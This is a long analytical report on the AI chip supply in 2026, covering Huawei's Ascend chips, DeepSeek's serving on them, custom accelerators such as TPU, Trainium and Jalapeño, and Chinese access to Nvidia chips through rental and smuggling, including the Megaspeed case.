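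The forecast of a seventeenfold gap now looks less certain. Huawei says its Ascend 960 is nine months ahead of schedule and will be ready in the first quarter of 2027 with twice the performance of the 950, while Nvidia's Rubin Ultra has reportedly been delayed to 2028. Epoch AI also expects a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027, but its estimate compares Rubin with the 950. Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the 960.

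An early 960 would also beat the H200 in both arithmetic speed and bandwidth, which McGuire did not expect before the last quarter of 2027. That would count against his forecast for individual chips, but less against his forecast of total output unless Huawei could also get enough memory. Huawei has reportedly told customers that the 960DT will depend largely on South Korean HBM.

### How the domestic share can rise while supply stays small

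Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market is growing fast. JPMorgan estimates that domestic chips met about 40% of China's demand for AI infrastructure in 2025 and will meet about 80% in 2028, according to UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, although Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that he gave no sales figures.

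Domestic chips' share of the Chinese market can rise because their sales grow or because imports fall. Suppose China buys 1 million domestic chips and 1.5 million equally fast imports, giving domestic chips a 40% share. If imports then drop to 250,000 while domestic sales stay the same, that share doubles to 80%, but the country's total supply falls by half. Both American controls and Beijing's own limits on purchases have held down China's imports.

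Domestic production has grown as well. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Some of that increase comes from higher prices, which raise market share measured by revenue but add no computing power. The same article reports that Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. But Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in the three months to late October, not far below the $3 billion a quarter that Huawei expects to average in 2026.

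Chinese chips have not fully replaced imports, since buyers are still waiting for them. Some companies that ordered Huawei's 950DT in the autumn of 2026 face delivery dates in the second half of 2027, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. Xu says Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot meet demand at home. Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures* reports that the founder of the AI company MiniMax rated its new M4 model only 50 out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power.

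### Serving models on Chinese chips

Chinese processors have come closest to replacing Nvidia's in serving models. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek still produced most of its tokens on Western hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December 2026 DeepSeek was serving its V4.1 Flash model to large numbers of users on Ascend 950s, and that it published the software it uses to do so.

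DeepSeek also released about two hours of live data. Each Huawei 950DT decoded 42% as many tokens as an Nvidia Blackwell chip and earned $17.60 an hour, compared with $47.50 for Blackwell. Users waited 277 milliseconds for the first token on Huawei's chips and 205 on Nvidia's. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that when both chips answer users at the same speed, the 950DT's decoding output falls to about 30% of Blackwell's. In prefill, the 950DT handled 26,030 tokens per second and the Nvidia chip 77,740, about three times as many.

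These results fit the specifications. The 950DT has half of Blackwell's memory bandwidth but less than a quarter of its 8-bit arithmetic speed, so it should do better at decoding than at prefill. Software also made a large difference. After DeepSeek rewrote its code and spread the model over 64 chips instead of 32, each chip's decoding speed rose from about 2,500 to 6,800 tokens per second.

Deutsche Bank estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of about 80% on this service. It warns that other companies may earn less, because DeepSeek probably pays Huawei less for chips than they would. Few of them could match DeepSeek's engineering either, although they can now copy its published code. DeepSeek has not abandoned Nvidia, and its software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or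 2028.

### Training models on Chinese chips

Training is harder to move to Chinese chips than serving. An operator can serve a model from many separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep running. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, so slow links or a single faulty chip can hold up the others. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

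Developers have since had more success. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei said it had used 1,000 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the announcement to the Shenzhen government. Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes much less computing power than pre-training, which builds the model from the start.

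China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, entirely on Huawei chips, using 8,192 910Cs. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số* describes how China Telecom's engineers fitted the model to the hardware. They used 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made better use of the 910C's strength in large matrix multiplications and sped up training by about 10%. Changing how they divided the work between chips added another 16%.

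On paper, 8,192 910Cs equal about 6,600 H100s. McGuire put the largest American data centre of late 2025 at the equivalent of 275,000 H200s. Global Times, a state newspaper, reported that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 model from start to finish on 50,000 Chinese chips. If each was as fast as a 910C, together they would equal about 40,000 H100s. The newspaper does not name the chip or say how long the training took, so the total computing used is unknown.

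These cases show that Chinese companies can train large models without Nvidia, but not that they can train one equal to the best American models. Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs judged in December 2026 that a lack of foreign chips still hampers China's most demanding training. Alibaba expects to train most of its future models entirely on domestic chips and has begun using T-Head chips for its next generation. Huawei's large 950DT systems, designed mainly for training, were still in testing in early December, with volume deliveries due around the end of the year.

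## Whether custom chips reduce dependence on Nvidia or move it elsewhere

Chinese companies turned to their own processors partly because they could not buy enough of Nvidia's. The largest American AI companies can buy Nvidia's best chips, yet Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have designed custom chips, which are AI chips built by or for one large user. These chips have reduced Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power. But most are made in the same TSMC factories as Nvidia's chips and use the same HBM, and several depend on one design partner, Broadcom.

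### Why large users design their own chips

An AI company pays for computing every time someone uses its model. *Beyond Nvidia* (Kumari, 2026) traces the interest in custom chips mainly to this recurring cost. Nvidia designs its chips for many customers and many tasks, including training. A company that knows which models it will run, and how people use them, can design a chip without the features it does not need and use the money and electricity for what limits it most.

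For OpenAI, that limit is electricity. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that the company is shorter of power for its data centres than of money or floor space, so it designed its chip to produce as many tokens per watt as possible.

Custom chips also avoid Nvidia's profit margin. Large American buyers seem to have paid about five times what the parts in an H200 cost. The difference covers Nvidia's engineering and software as well as its profit. A company with its own design instead pays Broadcom's margin, which Shan and colleagues describe as lower but still high. Epoch AI's figures for one quarter of 2026 imply that Google pays Broadcom and other suppliers about $12,500 per TPU, compared with about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The real saving is smaller than this gap, because the chips differ in speed and memory and the TPU price leaves out Google's own design work.

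Design costs are the same however many chips the company makes. If the design cost $1 billion (an illustrative figure) and each chip saved $10,000, the company would break even at 100,000 chips. A company that needed only 5,000 would spend $200,000 per chip on design alone. Kumari adds that low yields, scarce memory and the cost of new software and servers can cancel the savings even for a large buyer.

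### Who does what

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how companies divide the work. OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed connectivity expertise, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom also handled what OpenAI (2026) calls silicon implementation, turning the logical design into a physical layout that a factory can make. Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer, worked on the circuit boards and racks. TSMC makes the logic die on a 3-nanometre process, and Shan and colleagues think Samsung probably supplies the HBM.

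Broadcom does similar work for several of OpenAI's competitors. Its six core customers include Google, Meta and Anthropic (Hsiao, 2026, *Broadcom advances OpenAI custom chip program, expands Anthropic AI compute initiative*). Broadcom has agreed to design and supply Google's TPUs through 2031 (Tom's Hardware, *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*). It expects $58 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, expects that revenue to roughly double in each of the next two years (The Daily Upside, *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner*).

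A customer that controls its chip's core design could in principle take a later generation of the chip to another partner, which is harder to do with a chip bought from Nvidia. But it would have to repeat much of the layout and networking work, and Google's agreement through 2031 suggests that even the most experienced designer prefers to stay with its current partner.

### The main programmes

| Chip | Used for | Status in early December 2026 |
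|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i) | Earlier generations in wide use; Google announced the eighth in April 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | Training and inference | In wide use |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Inference | In use |
| Microsoft Maia 300 | Inference | Large deployments planned from 2027 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Inference only | First deployment planned by the end of 2026, most production in late 2027 |

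Google has the oldest programme, having begun work on TPUs more than a decade ago to speed up its search engine. Until recently it kept the chips in its own data centres, where customers could rent them. It now sells some to other companies, and Oracle will offer them in its cloud from 2027. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects a small part of the revenue from its TPU sales agreements in 2026 and most of it in 2027, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips*.

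Amazon said in July 2026 that its custom-chip business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $25 billion. Its Bedrock service, which gives customers access to AI models, runs much of its inference on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon also says that Trainium3 offers up to 40% better performance for its price than Trainium2, but this doesn't show how Trainium compares with Nvidia's chips. The company is considering selling chips for use in customers' own data centres, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip*.

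Microsoft is further behind. It unveiled Maia 300 on 12 October 2026 and plans to make it the main inference chip for its own products. The company expects the chip to produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than leading GPU systems. Reuters reported that Microsoft had been in talks with TSMC to secure capacity for more than 300,000 of the chips for delivery in 2027, and that it eventually aimed for more than a million. Andrew Wall, who manages the programme, said the figures "don't reflect the scale of our program".

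In August, Shan and colleagues wrote that Microsoft's and Meta's custom-chip programmes had not made a successful start, despite running much longer than OpenAI's. This understates Microsoft's progress, since its Maia 200 chip already runs Microsoft 365 Copilot and some OpenAI models. But Nvidia's hardware still handles most Copilot work, and Maia's effect on Microsoft's purchases from Nvidia depends largely on chips that TSMC has yet to make.

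OpenAI expects to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). On 1 December The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre that it would lease from SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank (CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*). A rack of 128 Jalapeños and the rack of host computers beside it draw about 160 kilowatts together, so 300 megawatts could power at most:

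300,000 ÷ 160 × 128 = 240,000 chips

Cooling would reduce the number somewhat. Each Jalapeño has six HBM4 stacks, so this one site could need more than 1.4 million of them.

### How Jalapeño compares with Nvidia's chips

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three openly available models. On the largest, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño generated 694 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 182 for the Nvidia system.

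The SemiAnalysis team watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The test used single prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. AI agents have longer exchanges with many turns, which make it harder for a system to store and move the KV cache. A chip that does well on this benchmark could therefore do worse in practice.

Nvidia's newer Rubin is a fairer comparison, because it also uses HBM4 and was already starting to ship when OpenAI published its results. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with Rubin using figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had released in July. They found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar. The Rubin results relied on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Shan and colleagues estimate that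 this cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. The Jalapeño results did not use it, so adding it could give OpenAI a large cost advantage. But the software for both chips was immature, and Nvidia can improve its own too.

Jalapeño's efficiency comes partly from its balance of memory and arithmetic. The chip has a bandwidth of 15.4 TB per second and a power rating of 700 watts. A Rubin has 22 TB per second but draws at least 1,800 watts:

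15,400 ÷ 700 = 22 GB per second for each watt

22,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 12 GB per second for each watt

This gives Jalapeño an advantage in decoding. Rubin uses much of its extra power for arithmetic, which helps with training. OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training and says it will keep deploying chips from Nvidia and other suppliers widely for both training and inference.

The project also shows that a well-equipped company can do without CUDA. Within two months, OpenAI's engineers had used the company's Codex coding tool to get all three test models running well, although none had been part of the original production plan. Shan and colleagues conclude that CUDA's advantage is "potentially dead". That may be true for the leading AI companies, but each new family of models still needs its own code, and some routines for Jalapeño are about 3,000 lines long. The example is less relevant to a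 small company without OpenAI's engineers or tools.

### Chips that avoid HBM

Groq and Cerebras have tried to avoid the HBM shortage by using SRAM instead. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) compares their designs. Groq's LPX spreads a model over many small chips, and a compiler schedules every step in advance so that the chips need no caches. Cerebras makes a single chip the size of a wafer, with memory distributed across it.

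A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 GB. An LPX chip holds 500 MB, so:

500 ÷ 0.5 = 1,000 LPX chips

500 ÷ 288 ≈ 1.7, or two Rubins

At one byte per parameter, the numbers rise to 2,000 and four. The users' KV caches also take up memory. In the earlier Llama 2 70B example, the cache for one 128,000-token conversation was 42.9 GB, which would fill another 86 LPX chips. Newer models have much smaller caches, but the total still grows with the number of users and usually with the length of their conversations.

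In return, the operator gets speed, because an LPX chip can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, while a Rubin needs 13 milliseconds to read its much larger one. The LPX also has so little computing power relative to its memory bandwidth that about 8 operations per byte keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 758 for a Rubin, so decoding leaves far less of the chip idle.

Tschand and colleagues propose using Rubin and LPX chips together. The Rubins process the prompt and keep the parts of the KV cache that grow with the conversation, while the LPX chips hold the model's weights and the parts of its working memory that stay the same size. They modelled this system with a fixed power budget, just large enough for the LPX chips to hold each model. For GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, the budget was 590 kilowatts.

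At its fastest, the combined system generated tokens for each user 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as Rubins with speculative decoding. When users could wait longer, Rubins alone produced 1.1 to 2.1 times as many tokens in total. The combined system therefore makes financial sense when customers will pay extra for speed, as they might for a voice assistant or a coding agent that someone is watching, and when there are enough of them to keep a thousand chips busy. For background work, HBM is cheaper.

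These results come from a model based on measurements of Blackwell chips and published specifications, and the team did not test LPX hardware. Most of the team works at Nvidia, so chips without HBM may supplement Nvidia's systems more than replace them.

Ordinary DRAM is cheaper than HBM but slower. At the speed of one DDR4 module, reading 500 GB would take about 20 seconds. SambaNova's SN40L therefore stores many models in a large pool of ordinary DRAM but runs them from SRAM and HBM. This could yield more memory from the same number of wafers, because HBM uses far more wafer area per gigabyte. But the chip still needs some HBM, and ordinary DRAM is also scarce.

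### How far Nvidia's share has fallen

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of the accumulated AI computing power it tracks worldwide, measured in H100-equivalents, fell from 100% in early 2022 to 65% at the end of 2025, while Google's TPUs reached 18%.

Nvidia's share fell by less than the starting figure suggests. Epoch AI counts TPUs only from 2023, although Google had used them for years, so Nvidia's true share in 2022 was below 100%. The figure for the end of 2025 is more reliable because older TPUs were slow and would add little to the total. It leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's custom chips, but these companies have made far fewer than Google and Amazon.

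Google has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia. TPUs provide about three-quarters of its computing power, and at the end of 2025 it owned more AI computing power than any other company. It still offers Nvidia chips to its cloud customers, and those chips probably account for part of the remaining quarter.

TPUs also seem to be gaining on Nvidia's chips. Google's share of the accumulated total is 28% as large as Nvidia's (18 ÷ 65), compared with 34% in McGuire's estimate for chips made in 2025 alone. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference is only a rough sign of the trend. The research firm Omdia expects custom chips to outsell GPUs by volume as soon as 2028, though chip counts can be a poor measure of computing power when some chips are much faster than others.

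Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which its rivals also need, rose sharply in 2025 even as custom chips spread.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have bought

Anthropic's share prospectus shows what reducing reliance on Nvidia can involve. The company runs its models on TPUs, Trainium and chips from Nvidia and AMD. It has signed five-year leases with Broadcom for TPU equipment, with rent of about $161.2 billion before interest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Adding up the deals that the article lists gives:

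| Hardware | Value of deals ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs, from Broadcom, Google and others | 401–426 | 51–53% |
| Nvidia GPUs, from four cloud companies | up to 251 | 31–32% |
| Amazon's cloud, including Trainium | at least 110 | about 14% |
| AMD GPUs | more than 20 | about 3% |

The totals are approximate because they mix minimum payments, upper limits and estimates, but they still show that Anthropic has committed far more money to Google's chips than to Nvidia's. The TPU deals are also harder to leave. Anthropic can end its Broadcom leases only if there is a default, and it must pay Google $114.5 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. But it can cancel its largest Nvidia deal, which is with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

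Broadcom depends on Anthropic in turn. It expects to sell about 32 gigawatts of computing through the start of 2028, roughly half of it to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Broadcom has also guaranteed part of the debt behind a $63 billion purchase of equipment for Anthropic to lease, and could owe up to about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warned that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia chips, because fewer companies use them. A custom chip can therefore tie a buyer and its supplier together more closely than an ordinary purchase would.

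Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. When Anthropic moves work from Nvidia chips to TPUs, it relies less on Nvidia and more on Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. Anthropic has limited that risk by using several kinds of chip, which gives it more choice than a company that uses only one, although its engineers have to adapt their software to each.

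OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs from Google, according to a person familiar with the matter in The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips as part of its AI build-out*, although the two companies have not settled the terms. OpenAI had already started renting TPUs in 2025. According to Outlook Business, it needs more computing power now, and its own chip, Jalapeño, will take time to manufacture and install in large numbers. Buying TPUs would reduce OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia, but Broadcom helps develop both TPUs and Jalapeño, and TSMC makes the logic dies for both.

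### What custom chips do about the shortages

The case that custom chips reduce dependence on Nvidia is strongest for companies that already use them at scale. Google runs most of its own computing on TPUs, and Anthropic has enough alternatives to negotiate with Nvidia from a better position. Microsoft and OpenAI still rely heavily on Nvidia and are only beginning to deploy their own chips in large numbers.

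The case that dependence has merely moved rests on the factories. TrendForce notes that Jalapeño leaves OpenAI competing with Nvidia for advanced wafers, HBM and packaging. How much a custom chip helps depends on which of these is scarcest. With 24 stacks of HBM4, a manufacturer could make three Rubins or four Jalapeños:

| | 3 Rubins | 4 Jalapeños |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 66 | 62 |
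| 4-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 105 | 54 |
| Large logic dies | 6 | 4 |
| Rated power (kilowatts) | 5.4–6.9 | 2.8 |

If HBM is the limit, OpenAI gets about the same memory bandwidth, and so roughly the same decoding potential, from either chip. If electricity or logic wafers are the limit, it gets considerably more from Jalapeño. HBM is currently the scarcest component, so Jalapeño saves power and money but does little to increase the number of users that the world's memory supply can serve. It also provides only half as much arithmetic, which would be a serious loss for training.

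The shortage of memory and wafers also protects Nvidia. Custom chips should push Nvidia's prices down, because large customers can threaten to buy elsewhere. But during the shortage, companies such as Google and OpenAI cannot expand production of their own chips at will, and Nvidia can sell whatever they decline to buy to someone else. The threat will be more effective once factories have spare capacity.

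Smaller companies cannot spread the cost of a design over hundreds of thousands of chips, so they benefit from custom chips mostly by renting them, such as TPUs from Google or Trainium from Amazon. AI may also make chip design cheaper. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the circuit area of Jalapeño's matrix unit by about 10%. It says the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting from the hiring of the first team members. Cheaper design could let more companies enter the market, but they would still need capacity from TSMC and the memory makers, where companies that place large orders years in advance have an advantage.

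### Intel and Samsung as alternatives to TSMC

A chip designer that wants to depend less on TSMC needs another foundry. Outside China, Intel and Samsung are the main alternatives for advanced logic, but both are far smaller in this market.

Several companies have tried foundries other than TSMC. Groq chose Samsung in 2023 for its next generation of chips. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would use Intel to make one of its own chip designs, and in 2025 Tesla agreed to a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make its AI6 chip in Texas. TSMC still makes the main custom chips for language models. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a chip made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and the company chose TSMC again for Maia 300.

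Switching foundries is slow because engineers fit a chip's physical layout to one foundry's process. To move the chip, they must redo much of the layout and test it again, and the new factory's yield may be lower. Switching also doesn't remove the need for HBM, and a customer that chose Samsung might end up buying both logic and memory from it. An SRAM chip made by Samsung would avoid both TSMC and HBM, but at the LPX's capacity, a trillion-parameter model would need a thousand of them.

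## Whether smuggling and rented computing undo the controls

Chinese companies get much of their computing power from chips that the United States does not let them buy. The think tank IFP estimates that chips rented abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Smuggling was always against the rules, but renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

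### Which routes were legal, and when

A Chinese company can get access to a restricted chip in three ways. A smuggler can bring the chip into China without a licence, the company can rent it from a foreign firm that keeps it outside China, or a subsidiary can buy it for the company's own data centre abroad.

| Route | October 2022 to November 2023 | November 2023 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
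|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence (diversion) | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Renting chips in a foreign company's data centre abroad | Legal | Legal according to BIS's advice at the time, though BIS now disputes this | Needs a licence above the equivalent of about 758 H100s |
| Buying chips for a Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Usually legal | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

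Chinese companies made heavy use of rented computing. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained AI systems on about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. INF said it does no military research and complies with American rules, according to Tom's Hardware. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance moved more of their training to Singapore and Malaysia after Washington tightened the controls in April 2025, and TechSpot reports that they used foreign-owned data centres to stay within the law.

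A Chinese company could even rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks this has probably happened, although little is known about it. Tan also thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer to rent in other countries, because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. The November rule does not cover American data centres, although ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that BIS will clarify this.

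Chinese companies have found it much harder to own chips abroad than to rent them. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk says the H200s would have roughly doubled the computing power China gets from rented chips, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

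Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made two separate estimates, one from chips that left legitimate supply chains and one from sales inside China, where dealing in smuggled chips is legal.

The first method starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up for undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of diversion has come to light. It bases that rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median is 530,000.

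The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling and gets a median of 700,000.

Both methods depend on guesses about hidden activity. Epoch thinks the detection rate could be from 10 to 80%, and the known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% rate as at an 80% rate. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the alleged total.

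Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

Customs data provide a better check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with large-scale smuggling. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone.

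Researchers have traced far fewer chips through documents. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named, so it considers its totals far too low.

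### What prosecutions have established

Courts have confirmed only a tiny part of the estimated total. Among the cases Epoch lists, one plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, about 0.3% of Epoch's central estimate.

In the largest prosecution, which is still unproven, the Justice Department indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the rest went there too. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of chips reached China.

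### How much computing China rents

IFP expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. IFP added up four sources: Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives the totals in H100-equivalents:

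2026: 1 million rented ÷ 4.6 million in total ≈ 22%

2027: 2.8 million rented ÷ 8.8 million in total ≈ 32%

Under IFP's October 2026 forecast, rented chips would provide 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China adds in 2027. BIS restricted large rentals after the forecast was published, so the 2027 figure is best read as what might have happened without the new rule.

The amount of US computing power that China rents is hard to check because cloud companies do not publish customer lists. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those sold to China, those sold to companies that do not rent out chips, and those used by American AI developers. The lower limit comes from reported rental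 deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

The estimated share depends heavily on how it is modelled. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that remote access provided more than a third of China's computing power, but by November it had revised this to about a fifth. Rented chips matter more for training, because data centres abroad tend to have larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power that China could use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

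About 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. This concentration makes large rentals easier to police than smuggling, since data centres of this size are difficult to hide or move.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and took its present name in 2023. Its assets then grew about 90-fold in a year to almost $3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). It put Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and apparently rented them to customers in China. BIS's advice allowed such rentals at the time, but investigators want to know whether Megaspeed also shipped chips to China.

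The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. That September, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to a New York Times report recounted in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. American officials worried that the company would send the equipment elsewhere after the visit. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

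In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026)).

The most specific public evidence is a gap in the number of chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found servers equivalent to only about 86,000:

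136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

This does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China when the first allegations became public in October 2025, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In December 2025, Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" of illegal transfers.

The case became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026, after the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The newspaper said American intelligence agencies had determined that she was passing information to Beijing. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November (WSVN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*). The same day, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not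 concluded whether she was a spy. Singapore's investigators had found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime, although they suspected she had played down her role at Megaspeed. China called the spying accusations groundless.

On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Three days later President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to protect relations with China. The Commerce and Justice departments then published their own account of the investigation, which still referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

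The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on 23 November, its first additions to the Entity List since October 2025 (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). One of the six is an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted chips and the listing is a mistake. The department cited a risk that chips could reach unauthorised users (Qazinform, *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)), which is a lower standard than proof of a crime.

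Megaspeed says that its business is lawful, that Alice Huang left in August 2025, and that outside lawyers are conducting an internal investigation. It has not answered the specific allegations. A report by Culper Research, which profits when the share prices of companies it criticises fall, quoted an employee as saying that Alice Huang was "actually still our boss".

### The claim about Blackwell chips

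In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a posted analysis that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk describes the evidence as a "fingerprint" in six models. Even if DePue is right, the companies may not have broken the law, because they could have rented the chips abroad.

None of the four companies is known to have confirmed the claim. China's embassy dismissed as entirely unfounded an earlier accusation that Moonshot had trained partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Some evidence supports the claim about DeepSeek, because the performance data it published for Huawei's chips also covered Blackwell. This suggests that DeepSeek has used Blackwell chips to serve models, but does not show that it used them for training.

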